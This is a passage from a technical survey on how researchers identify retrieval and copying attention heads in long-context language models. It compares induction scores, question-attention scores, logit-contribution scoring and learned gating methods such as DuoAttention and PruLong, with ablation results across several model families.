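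Even without attention sinks, distant attention may carry little information. Oskin excluded sinks and found that 17.3% of the remaining attention went to function tokens, such as commas and articles, at least 65 tokens back, while induction targets received only 3.4%. Copying from the positions attended to by the leading heads that attend to these function tokens improved a simple next-word prediction by at most 0.14 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 points for the best copying heads. A profile of attention by distance would not distinguish between these two kinds of heads.

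Ghaddar and colleagues compared the two approaches on four Qwen3 models. They restricted three quarters of the heads to the most recent 1,024 tokens, choosing them either by low induction and echo scores or by a high share of attention within that window.

| Model size (parameters) | Needle tests: induction and echo | Needle tests: distance | LongBench: induction and echo | LongBench: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
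| 1.7 billion | 47.8 | 10.6 | 19.8 | 18.4 |
| 8 billion | 64.9 | 22.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| 14 billion | 71.3 | 30.2 | 35.9 | 33.6 |
| 30 billion | 37.2 | 41.2 | 18.8 | 21.1 |

Induction and echo scores gave much better needle-test results in three of the four models, but on LongBench the approaches were about equal. One would expect this if repeated text mainly identifies heads that copy exact strings. The printed formula for the induction score points to the token before the earlier match, so if the code follows it, the comparison may underestimate the method. A search over combinations of heads beat both rankings in every case, which suggests that scoring heads one at a time misses how they work together.

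Profiles also change with the input. Donhauser and colleagues found that some heads are almost always local, while others switch from one token to the next. They could treat up to 60% of heads as local without hurting results when the labels were fixed, and up to 90% when they chose again at each token using the full attention weights. When they asked a question unrelated to the long text, almost every head beyond the first layer was local. Repeated text, by contrast, gives every token in the second copy an earlier match.

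### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy concepts

Tests on random tokens can reveal only the copying of single tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) also looked for heads that copy whole words or names, which they call concepts, and compared them with heads that copy single tokens. They scored heads by activation patching, which measures a head's effect on the output and not just its attention.

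To find concept-copying heads, researchers build a prompt with random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeats the random tokens and the "w". In a second prompt, different random tokens replace the whole first half, so the model has nothing to copy. The researchers take one head's output at the token just before the final "w" in the first prompt and insert it at the same place in the second. If this makes the model more likely to predict "ax" after the final "w", the head probably copied the whole word, since a head that copied only the next token would have made only "w" more likely.

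The test for token-copying heads uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the effect on the next token. The rankings of token-copying and concept-copying heads overlap little. Token-copying heads mostly attend to the next token, as expected of induction heads, while concept-copying heads attend to the end of the next word.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top heads in each ranking by replacing their activity with an average. The model had to continue lists of ten words by copying the words or giving their translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the two sets of heads had nearly opposite effects.

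| Task | Token-copying heads disabled | Concept-copying heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

The model still copies English words under both treatments because it can copy them either way. The opposite effects are strong evidence that the rankings identify heads with different functions, since general damage from disabling heads would not produce opposite effects.

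With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. But Wu and colleagues found that rewording failed after they disabled 100 retrieval heads. Both results could be true if that larger set included some concept-copying heads.

The separation is weaker in other models. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling concept-copying heads also hurt the copying of random tokens, and in Pythia-6.9B, disabling token-copying heads also hurt translation. Pythia's training was much shorter, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that its two kinds of copying may still be partly fused.

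An induction score would mostly miss the concept-copying heads. In Llama-2-7B, their attention to the next random token reached 0.20 at most, while *What Survives the Reset* requires 0.3 for an induction head. (Feucht and colleagues weight attention by the size of the value vectors, which reduces the influence of sinks, so the figures are only roughly comparable.)

### Distance, meaning and mechanism

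Most induction tests cover very short distances. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses 50 random tokens shown twice, so the target is always 49 tokens back. A head that could see only the latest 128 tokens could still score 1. *What Survives the Reset* uses 128 tokens, Bajaj and colleagues use 1,000, and Tang and colleagues use about 2,500. These are all much shorter than the 50,000-token texts in Wu and colleagues' needle tests. A high score on a short sequence shows that a head can match a pattern, but not that it can do so over long distances.

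Published scores also disagree. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with a maximum of 0.98, so the average over all heads can't exceed about 0.32 and is probably far lower. Yet Bajaj and colleagues report an average of 0.34 for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The different test lengths seem unlikely to explain the gap, so a threshold from one paper may not apply to scores from another.

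Testing heads on exact matches in meaningless text may be less artificial at long range, where retrieval seems to depend heavily on exact words. Oskin hid an item in a long text and asked about it either by name or by a description that shared no content word with it. Descriptions worked at least nine times in ten when the item was 1,000 tokens back, but almost never at 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, even in a 70-billion-parameter model. The exact name still worked about nine times in ten at those distances.

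The induction score also measures only the attention part of Olsson and colleagues' definition. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* skips the test of a head's output, arguing that less relevant heads often pass it too. That is a reason not to use the output test alone, but it doesn't show that every head with the right attention pattern copies the token it attends to. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct next token on repeated random text.

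Disabling high-scoring heads gives more direct evidence of what they do. Bajaj and colleagues showed models a list of 500 random words, repeated one of them, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this probability fell from 0.0042 with the top induction head disabled to 0.0002 with the top 100 disabled, while disabling 100 random heads raised it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it stayed at about 0.0006 however many induction heads they disabled, so the experiment reveals little about what those heads do. They may need a match longer than one word before they affect the output.

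## Detecting heads that retrieve without copying the words

The copy-paste score and the induction score both depend on the same token appearing twice, but much ordinary retrieval does not. For example, a user may ask where Ana works, and the only relevant line in months of chat may be "I start at the bakery on Monday". Researchers have tried two alternatives. One measures whether a head attends to the right passage while the model reads the question. The other measures whether the head's output makes the correct answer more likely, regardless of which word the head attends to.

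### Attention from the question to the evidence

Zhang and colleagues score a head by the attention it sends from the question to the passages that answer it. They call this measure QRscore and the selected heads QRHeads. If q is the question and D the set of passages containing the evidence, the question-attention score of a head is

(1/|q|) · Σ a(i, j), with i running over the tokens of q and j over the tokens of D

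where a(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j, and |q| is the number of tokens in the question. The result is the share of attention that an average question token gives to the evidence. A head's final score is the mean over all the questions in the detection set.

The table shows an invented head reading the question about Ana, with her message about the bakery as the evidence.

| Question token | Attention to Ana's message |
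|---|---|
| Where | 0.02 |
| does | 0.01 |
| Ana | 0.35 |
| work | 0.40 |
| now | 0.02 |
| ? | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.20 |

A head that spread its attention evenly over a chat history of 115,000 tokens would give a 100-token message less than 0.001 of its attention, so 0.20 is a very high score. A head with that score could still easily fail the copy test, which counts only the most-attended token.

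Calculating the score requires someone to mark which passages contain the evidence, but it doesn't require a reference answer or a reply from the model. A head's score therefore doesn't drop when the model answers in its own words or answers wrongly. But the score is coarse. A head that attends to a comma in the right message gets the same score as one that attends to "bakery", and the score doesn't measure the head's output.

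A small set of questions is enough to detect these heads. For chat histories and books, Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions, each answerable from a single conversation. For search, they used 128 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They repeated detection for search with three separate samples of 128 questions. Any two of the resulting lists of the top 64 heads shared at least 51 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and at least 50 in Qwen2.5-7B, and search scores differed by no more than 0.3 points.

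Heads found on shorter texts also work on longer ones, with some loss. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads found on 32,000-token inputs recovered 85.2% of the evidence in chat histories of up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 85.6% for heads found at the full length. The gap was wider on two search tasks, where they scored 63.9 and 67.2 points respectively.

### Masking 32 heads of Llama-3.1-8B

Zhang and colleagues masked the top 32 question-attention heads and the top 32 copy-paste heads in turn in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of its heads each time, and ran the needle test. Masking the question-attention heads made the model fail almost completely, a much larger drop than masking the copy-paste heads caused.

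This result is surprising because the test should have favored the copy-paste heads, which were selected using needle tests, while the question-attention heads were selected using chat histories. Only a quarter of the heads were on both lists, so the two methods selected mostly different heads rather than ranking the same ones differently.

In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the top 16 question-attention heads again did more damage than masking the top 16 copy-paste heads, but the gap narrowed at 32 heads. In this model, the new score is mainly better at picking the first few heads.

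One possible explanation is that question-attention heads act earlier. If the model fails to locate the evidence while it reads the question, nothing directs the copying heads to it. But if some copying heads are missing, others can copy the same words. Zhang and colleagues don't test this account, and they acknowledge that they can't fully explain why the heads they identify work.

### How much comes from the score and how much from the data

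The comparison changes two things at once, because the new heads were found with a different score and on more realistic text. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues also computed the question-attention score on needle tests. They then used the top 16 heads from each version to rank passages in search tasks and chat histories.

| Score | Detection data | Search, Llama-3.1-8B | Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Chat recall, Llama-3.1-8B | Chat recall, Qwen2.5-7B |
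|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-paste | Needle tests | 43.4 | 27.4 | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Question attention | Needle tests | 46.8 | 30.9 | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| Question attention | Natural Questions | 47.5 | 31.9 | 83.9 | 80.2 |
| Question attention | Chat histories | 47.1 | 32.1 | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Changing the score improves search by about 3.5 points in both models, far more than realistic data, which adds at most another 1.2. Chat recall in Llama is the exception, where realistic data adds as much as 2.2 points and the score adds 1.9. Part of the gain from the data may reflect familiarity with the format, because the detection and test questions come from the same collection.

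This test also favors the new score because it ranks passages by the attention they receive from the question, which is what the score selects heads for. The masking result is better evidence that the model uses these heads, because the model had to produce an answer in that experiment.

In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took heads detected using Natural Questions and applied them unchanged to other tasks, including one in which Qwen3-8B has to follow a path through a long list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5%, although they gave it much less attention.

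Ye and colleagues then made every head in the model attend more to the tokens that 16 of these heads attended to most. On lists of 16,000 tokens, this raised the model's score from 19 to 33, compared with only 20 when the tokens were selected using 16 random heads. The selected heads had evidently located information that the rest of the model was not using. Because attention fades in longer texts, a fixed threshold for the question-attention score would find fewer heads there, even if the same heads still attended to the right place, so ranking the heads is safer.

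The heads don't seem specific to one kind of question either. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ranked question-attention heads separately for eight tasks of extracting facts from company filings. In each of three models, disabling the heads chosen for one task broadly hurt performance on the others too.

### Subtracting attention under an empty question

Some passages draw attention regardless of the question, perhaps because of their position or an unusual phrase. When Zhang and colleagues rank passages, they correct for this by running the model a second time with "N/A" in place of the question. They subtract the attention each passage receives in the second run from the attention it received in the first.

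Suppose one passage scores 0.12 under the real question and 0.10 under "N/A", while another scores 0.06 and 0.01. Subtracting the "N/A" score leaves 0.02 for the first passage and 0.05 for the second, so the second now ranks higher. This correction comes from an earlier ranking method that used all of a model's heads.

Zhang and colleagues apply the subtraction only when they rank passages. Neither their formula for choosing heads nor Ye and colleagues' version of it includes the subtraction. A head that attends to any conspicuous sentence could therefore earn a high question-attention score on needle tests without using the question. Realistic passages reduce this risk because the evidence looks much like the text around it.

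### Reading the question alone

In Zhang and colleagues' method, the question follows the text, so its tokens can take in information from the text in the lower layers before a head in a higher layer uses them as queries. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevent this in *HeadMem*. They want to store a document before anyone asks about it, so they need heads that can find evidence using only the question.

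They first run the text through the model in chunks of 4,096 tokens and keep each head's keys. Later they run the question through the model by itself and compare its queries with the stored keys. For each question token i, a head's attention to the answer is

a_i = Σ softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d), with j running over the answer's tokens

where q_i is the query, k_j is a stored key, d is the number of entries in each, and the softmax covers the whole text. The head's score is the average of a_i over the question's tokens, then over 80 questions on 16,000-token texts, with equal weight for each of five types of task. The queries and keys carry no position information, so distance plays no part.

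Ma and colleagues keep the 16 highest-scoring heads and use them to select 2,048 tokens for the model to reread for each new question. With texts of 128,000 tokens, the selection for Llama-3.1-8B contained the answer to 80.9% of the development questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard search method based on matching words. They also tried the "N/A" subtraction but left it out.

The choice of query tokens matters a great deal. When Ma and colleagues ranked heads by attention from the last token of the prompt instead of from the question's tokens, the selected heads retrieved far less evidence, no matter how many heads were kept. A likely reason is that each word of a question can attend to its own match in the text, whereas the last token has to represent the whole question.

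Scoring heads only by their attention from question tokens also favors heads that match words. When a question token occurs in the text, the selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B put 9.0% of that token's attention just after its occurrences, as induction heads do, compared with 0.4% for other heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the selected heads attend to the occurrence itself, as echo heads do. A score that doesn't require matching words can therefore select heads that match them if the detection questions share words with their evidence.

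Ma and colleagues tested how far the heads depend on shared words with NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle have almost no words in common. For example, the needle might be that Yuki lives by the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be which character has been to France. In texts of 8,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 34.8% of the questions correctly from the tokens the heads selected, compared with 31.7% from the full text and 9.0% from the tokens BM25 selected. At 128,000 tokens, it answered only 5.5% correctly from the heads' selections. The heads can evidently follow some links of meaning, but not reliably in very long texts.

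Heads can also miss evidence that is linked in a chain. In one task, a value passes through a series of five statements about variables, and the question gives only the value. The heads can look up the first statement, but nothing in the question identifies the others, and the selected tokens never included all five. When Ma and colleagues added the missing statements, the score on 128,000-token texts rose from 35.8 to 98.8. Placing the question after the text could in principle help, because the model could then carry the first variable's name into the question's tokens and use it to search for the next statement.

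### What a head writes toward the answer

All of these scores use only attention. Gema and colleagues' Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) instead scores a head by its output when the model generates the answer.

If a head's output reaches the end of the model unchanged, it adds u_y · Σ_j α_j · W_O v_j to the answer's logit, where u_y is the answer token's vocabulary direction, α_j is the attention weight on position j and v_j is the value there. Because this is a sum, each position has its own share:

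φ_j = α_j · (u_y · W_O v_j)

The first factor is how much the head attends to position j. The second is how much the answer's logit would rise if the head put all its attention there.

For the two heads in the "Yuki" example, this second factor is the contribution divided by the attention weight. Gema and colleagues chose the weights and contributions for illustration.

| | Attention to "Eiffel Tower" | Rise in the logit of "Yuki" per unit of attention | Contribution |
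|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.30 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Head B | 0.08 | 16.25 | 1.3 |

Head A would contribute nothing even if it put all its attention on the phrase.

Head B can get "Yuki" from "Eiffel Tower" because, by the later layers, a token's residual stream holds more than the token itself. If "Yuki" comes earlier in the sentence, lower layers can copy the name forward to the words that follow, and head B can then read it from there.

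### Comparing the needle with the rest of the text

A head might raise the logit of "Yuki" from every position in the text, for example because it favors names in general. To cancel such effects, Gema and colleagues subtract what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length would contribute. If the needle has n tokens and the whole text has N, the score at one step is

Σ φ_j over the needle − n/(N − n) · Σ φ_j over all other positions

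In their worked example, the needle makes up 12 of the text's 3,000 tokens and contributes 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, an average of 58.3 × 12/2,988 = 0.23 per 12 tokens. The head scores 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. A head that contributed equally from every position would score zero.

In this example, the rest of the text contributes about 12 times as much in total as the needle, yet the head scores high because each needle token contributes about 20 times as much as an ordinary one. A high score therefore shows that the head draws disproportionately on the needle, though most of its support for the answer may come from the rest of the text.

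The final score, which can be negative, averages these differences over every step at which the model writes a correct answer token. Runs count only if the reply contains more than half of the correct answer's words, so failed runs don't lower a head's score.

Copying is a special case of this scheme. Suppose that a head writes exactly the token it attends to and puts nearly all its attention on one token, and that the directions for different tokens barely overlap. Gema and colleagues prove that the head's contribution is then positive if and only if it passes the copy test. This result explains why the copy-paste score works well on ordinary needles.

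On NoLiMa, the best head's copy-paste score drops from 0.97 to 0.03. Gema and colleagues attribute this to heads attending to a word other than the answer, but that may be only part of the reason. NoLiMa's answer is the name of the character in the needle, so a head can copy it, but the name is only a small part of the needle. A head that perfectly copied a one-token name from a 12-token needle would score only 1/12, or about 0.08. With scores this low, chance could easily determine how the heads rank.

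### Disabling the selected heads in six models

Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on three sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma-3 and one of OLMo-3.1. They identified the heads using one set of NoLiMa questions, with texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, then disabled those heads while the models answered 800 other questions. They scored the replies with ROUGE-L, which here is roughly the share of the correct answer that appears in the reply in the right order. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads disabled.

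| How the heads were chosen (Qwen3-8B) | 5 disabled | 50 disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copy-paste score on ordinary needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copy-paste score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. In every model, disabling LOCOS heads lowered the score faster than disabling copy-paste heads. With 50 LOCOS heads disabled, the score was near zero in five models and 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

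Unlike the copy-paste score, LOCOS uses the head's output, does not require matching tokens, and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To isolate the effect of using the output, Gema and colleagues built an attention-only control that makes the same comparison but replaces φ_j with the attention weight α_j.

In Qwen3-8B, disabling the control's top 50 heads left a score of 0.148, compared with 0.337 for copy-paste heads found on the same data and 0.000 for LOCOS. More than half of LOCOS's improvement over copy-paste heads therefore needs no information about what a head writes. In Qwen3-32B, however, the control left a score of 0.346, far above the 0.077 for LOCOS. LOCOS also did better in Gemma-3-12B, and the two were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

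On Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, the attention-only control did better than LOCOS. With 20 heads disabled, the model scored 0.118 when the control chose the heads and 0.369 when LOCOS chose them, and the control was still ahead with 50 disabled. Gema and colleagues conclude that including the output makes the method more reliable across models but not always stronger. Results from six models in three families support this, but six are too few to predict which score will work better on a new model.

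The selected heads also contribute to retrieval when the words match. When Gema and colleagues disabled them and ran the ordinary needle test, performance fell in five of the six models, though less steeply than on NoLiMa. LOCOS appears to find both copying heads and heads that the copy test misses.

### Mixed results on other long-context tasks

Two further benchmarks were not used to choose the heads. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. A BABILong question might be, for example, where a football is after a character has carried it from room to room, with other characters' movements described in between. The text mentions every room many times, so copying a room's name isn't enough to answer correctly.

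Disabling 50 LOCOS heads reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Results for the other models were less consistent. Of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, disabling LOCOS heads caused a drop of at least 0.10 in eight and the largest drop of any method in six. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of the 12.

On MuSiQue, disabling copy-paste heads hurt performance more than disabling LOCOS heads in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B. On BABILong, disabling copy-paste heads slightly raised accuracy in three models, while disabling LOCOS heads lowered it in all six. Gema and colleagues suggest that models use both kinds of retrieval on MuSiQue. If so, neither score alone would find all the heads a model needs for such questions.

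### Whether the ablation test is circular

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer. Disabling them should lower that logit whether or not the heads retrieve anything, so the collapse on NoLiMa might only reflect how Gema and colleagues chose the heads.

They respond mainly with a control that disables the 50 lowest-ranked heads, all of which have negative scores. They describe these heads as contributing strongly to the answer, but mostly from outside the needle. Disabling them made no more difference than disabling random heads, whereas it should have hurt performance if any large contribution to the answer were enough.

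This control is weaker than it looks, because a head that reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score, as Gema and colleagues derive. In a 3,000-token text with a 12-token needle, the other positions would have to contribute 249 in total to bring the score down by 1. A head that reads the needle has the same effect if it lowers the answer's logit by 1. The bottom 50 may therefore include many heads that lower the answer's logit, and nobody would expect the model to do worse without them.

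Other parts of the study are stronger evidence against the objection. Gema and colleagues disable a head by averaging its query, which makes its attention roughly even across the text but leaves its values and output matrix unchanged. The head can no longer select which positions to attend to, but if it raised the answer's logit equally from every position, it would still do so.

The damage is also specific to retrieval. With the LOCOS heads disabled, the models could still say which country a city belongs to, answer questions about well-known facts and do simple sums. If these heads merely helped the model write correct answers, disabling them would have hurt these tasks too. Disabling the heads picked by the attention-only control, which ranks heads without using the answer's direction, also caused large drops in several models.

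### Heads that act through later layers

The formula for φ_j is approximate because it assumes that a head's output goes straight to the logits. In practice, the model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits. Later attention heads also take the head's output as part of their input and may amplify or cancel its effect. Feed-forward layers between the attention layers transform the residual stream in ways that no simple projection can capture.

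The rescaling does little harm because it affects all heads about equally at any one step. The later layers are a bigger problem, especially for early heads, whose output passes through many of them. A head could fetch information that only a later layer turns into the answer, and LOCOS would not count its contribution.

LOCOS should therefore favor late layers, and in some models its top heads are there. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values are in layers 29 to 34 of 36. But in Gemma-3-12B, the top ten groups range from the first layer to the last.

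Gema and colleagues checked the assumption in Gemma-3-27B using a tuned lens, a trained linear map that estimates how a layer's contents will affect the final output. The top heads were still mostly in the late layers, but now included two from layer 11. The corrected ranking closed much of the gap with the attention-only control when they disabled many heads, but did worse than plain LOCOS when they disabled few. Ignoring the later layers therefore doesn't fully explain the reversal in that model.

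In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the researchers used activation patching, which also captures indirect effects. They transferred one head's activity from a run with the needle to a run without a usable one and measured how much the correct answer's score rose relative to its closest competitor's. The top heads again came mainly from the upper layers, but few were the ones LOCOS had picked. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS had also picked several heads in the first layer that patching did not. Either their apparent contribution never reaches the output, or other heads compensate for them when the researchers test one at a time.

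Patching takes about a hundred times as much computation as LOCOS because it needs a separate run for every head, so Gema and colleagues tried it on only two models. They advise treating the heads LOCOS selects as important as a group, without assuming that each one is essential, because the two methods agree on so few individual heads.

In Qwen3-8B, Ye and colleagues place the question-attention heads in layers 17 to 20, well below the top LOCOS heads. This is consistent with middle layers locating the evidence and late layers turning it into an answer. Like the copy test, LOCOS examines only the steps at which the model writes the answer, so it would miss a head that acts only while the model reads the question.

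## Learned gates that test whether a head needs the distant context

The scores described so far are used to infer a head's role from what it attends to or writes. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao and colleagues instead measure how much the model's output changes when a head cannot attend to the distant context. They define retrieval heads as those that "significantly alter model outputs when restricted to recent tokens and attention sinks". The other heads, called streaming heads, can run on streaming attention.

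Testing one head at a time would miss heads that can substitute for each other, and a model with 1,024 heads has too many combinations to try. Xiao and colleagues therefore give every head an adjustable gate and train all the gates together.

### Training the gates

Each KV head has a gate value α between 0 and 1, which mixes two versions of the head's output:

α · (full attention) + (1 − α) · (streaming attention)

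Each gate has a value α that sets the mix of full attention, which covers the whole text, and streaming attention. During training, streaming attention covers only the first 128 tokens and the latest 256, and softmax divides all the attention among those. At α = 1 the head uses only full attention, and at α = 0 it uses only streaming attention and has no access to the tokens in between. Query heads that share a cache also share a gate, so Llama-2-7B has 1,024 gates and Llama-3-8B has 256.

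All the gates start at 1, and training changes only the gates, not the model's weights. Each training text is a passage from a book with ten passkeys of 32 random words hidden in it, followed by a request to recall them and the correct answers. The texts range from 1,000 tokens to a maximum that depends on the model, which is 32,000 for the long-context models. The training loss is

Σ (H_full[j] − H_mixed[j])² + 0.05 · Σ |α|

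where the first sum runs over the passkey tokens in the answers and the second over all the gates. H_full[j] is the original model's residual stream at token j after the last layer, and H_mixed[j] is the same for the model with gates.

The first term, the distillation loss, measures how far the gates move the model from its original state while it reproduces the passkeys. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every open gate. Training takes 2,000 steps, or several hours on eight GPUs.

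### How the penalty separates the heads

A simplified example shows how the two terms interact. Suppose that switching one head entirely to streaming attention adds c to the distillation loss, and that the model's final state changes in proportion to 1 − α. The total loss for this head is then

c(1 − α)² + 0.05α

which is lowest at α = 1 − 0.025/c, or at 0 if c is below 0.025.

| Loss from removing the distant context (c) | Final gate value |
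|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.975 |

At the start, the gated model is identical to the original, so only the penalty has any effect and every gate begins to close. A gate stops closing when closing it further would increase the distillation loss more than it would reduce the penalty. If a head barely uses the distant context, its gate closes completely.

Suppose two heads fetch the same word, and the output gets worse only if their gate values add up to less than 1. If closing both gates adds 0.25 to the output loss, the total loss is lowest when the values add up to 0.9. Gates of 0.45 and 0.45 give the same loss as 0.9 and 0. Because both gates start at 1 and respond identically, they would probably end at 0.45 each. But if one head were 10% more effective, the total loss would be lowest with that head's gate at 0.83 and the other at 0.

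Training the gates together works better here than testing one head at a time, which would find no effect from either head because the other would still fetch the word. However, a gate of 0.45 understates the importance of the pair. Suppose closing a third head would raise the loss by 0.05, giving it a gate of 0.5, and only one of the three heads can be kept. Ranking by gate value would keep the third head and close the other two, raising the loss by 0.25. Keeping one of the pair instead would raise it by only 0.05.

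### Choosing how many heads to keep

During inference, every gate has to be fully open or closed, because a head saves memory only if its cache drops the distant tokens. Xiao and colleagues choose what share of KV heads will keep a full cache and set the threshold to match. They used 25% for Llama-2-7B and 50% for Llama-3-8B. These shares are settings that worked well, not counts of retrieval heads, so they don't directly contradict the claim that fewer than 5% of heads are retrieval heads.

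Grouped-query attention may explain part of the difference between the two models, since in Llama-3-8B a whole group of heads keeps the distant context if any one of them needs it.

The table gives average scores on the 21 LongBench tasks for long-context versions of both models. In the last column, every head uses streaming attention, with a longer window so that the total cache is the same size as in *DuoAttention*.

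| Model | KV heads kept | Full attention | *DuoAttention* | Streaming in every head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 37.52 | 34.49 | 27.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 40.08 | 40.21 | 32.26 |

Llama-2-7B lost about 3 points on average but much more on some tasks. Its score fell from 34.0 to 25.5 on English questions about single documents and from 42.1 to 33.1 on summarizing dialogues. Llama-3-8B's large gains on two code-completion tasks offset a small drop in its average on the other tasks, from 40.2 to 39.7.

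These scores probably understate how much restricting heads hurts performance. The model processes the prompt in chunks and trims a streaming head's cache only after each chunk, so the head can still attend to everything earlier in the same chunk. Xiao and colleagues used chunks of 32,000 tokens, about as long as the context window of the Llama-2 model. Llama-2's streaming heads would therefore have had full attention over nearly all of each LongBench prompt. The restriction would have applied only to the last 50 tokens of the prompt, which the researchers processed as if the model had generated them, and to the reply.

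Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Cache Me If You Can* that chunk size matters. When they reduced it from 32,000 to 8,000 tokens, performance with *DuoAttention* and with their own method, PruLong, fell by up to 20%.

The needle tests on Llama-3-8B are stronger evidence. They used texts of up to about a million tokens, which take more than 30 chunks, and the model still found the needle at all depths with half its KV heads restricted. The gates were trained on texts of at most 32,000 tokens, so the selection of heads also worked on much longer ones.

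### Comparison with attention profiling

Xiao and colleagues compared their gates with attention profiling, which Tang and colleagues use in *RazorAttention*, by applying both to Mistral-7B with the same passkey texts. They then hid an eight-word passkey at 100 depths in a 30,000-word text and checked whether the model repeated it exactly. The gates chose much better heads than profiling did. Gates trained on ordinary text, with a loss on every token, did much worse than gates trained on passkeys.

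Both methods used the same texts, so a difference in data can't explain the gates' advantage over profiling. But the test task closely resembles the one used to train the gates, which favors them, and the comparison covers only one model. It also doesn't test profiling on the repeated random text for which Tang and colleagues designed their scores.

The restricted branch needs both the first tokens and the recent ones during training, because the gates identified retrieval heads less well with only one of the two. Without the first tokens, for example, a head that normally puts most of its attention on these tokens, using them as a sink, would have to shift that attention to recent text, so its output would change even if it never retrieved anything.

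### What a high gate value means

Unlike an attention score, a gate depends on the values a head reads. If a head attends strongly to distant commas whose values are almost identical to those of recent ones, removing the distant commas changes little, so the gate can close. The gate also reflects effects through later layers, which LOCOS does not measure. Because all the gates train together, each one reflects the effect of restricting its head while many others are also partly restricted.

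A high gate value doesn't show that a head copies anything. The head might help the question's tokens attend to the evidence, or carry information about the topic that another head uses. It might also not use the content of the distant tokens at all. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on distant tokens whose value vectors are near zero, and 0.1 on recent text. Under streaming attention, the recent text could receive all of the attention, making its contribution ten times as large. The head's output would then change a great deal, even though it had retrieved almost nothing from the distant tokens.

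The passkey task also makes part of the retrieval easy because the correct answers are in the training text. As in the needle test, an induction head can copy most of each passkey without using the request.

Gates that switch off a head's whole output test whether the model needs the head at all, rather than whether the head needs distant context. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) trains such gates to find heads that a model can do without. A gate of this kind could stay open for a head that attends only to the previous token, while the same head's gate in *DuoAttention* would close.

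*Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) sorts heads without running the model. It uses only W_Q and W_K to estimate how many independent directions matter when a head matches queries to keys. It classifies heads with few such directions as retrieval heads, and the rest as streaming heads. The method needs no passkeys or training, but it can't detect changes in a head's inputs, such as those that probably created new retrieval heads in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*.

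### Passkeys or natural text

Bhaskar and colleagues designed PruLong to improve on *DuoAttention* in three ways. It trains its gates on natural long texts, such as books and code repositories. Its loss measures how well the model predicts the next token instead of how far the model's final state has moved. During training, each gate is open or closed at random, with a learned probability.

They also swapped the training data to see how much it mattered. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with streaming attention in 70% of KV heads and chunks of 8,000 tokens. The middle task is answering questions using passages from a search system.

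| Method | Training text | Recall | Answering from passages | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | None | 95.2 | 59.5 | 55.0 |
| *DuoAttention* | Passkeys | 49.2 | 49.3 | 22.0 |
| *DuoAttention* | Natural text | 38.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 |
| PruLong | Passkeys | 65.2 | 55.3 | 23.0 |
| PruLong | Natural text | 91.4 | 61.1 | 38.0 |

Training *DuoAttention* on passkeys gives better recall than training it on natural text, as Xiao and colleagues found. Training four times as long on natural text barely helped. With PruLong, natural text gives better recall, by 26 points. Whether passkeys work better therefore depends on how the gates are trained. Even with *DuoAttention*, natural text nearly doubled the travel-planning score, which suggests that reciting random words doesn't identify all the heads that such a task needs.

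The comparison doesn't show which of PruLong's changes made natural text work. The next-token loss alone may not be enough, since Xiao and colleagues got poor results when they trained their gates on ordinary text with a language-modeling loss. Realistic data isn't always better. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained PruLong on a set of long-context instructions, recall dropped to 21.6.

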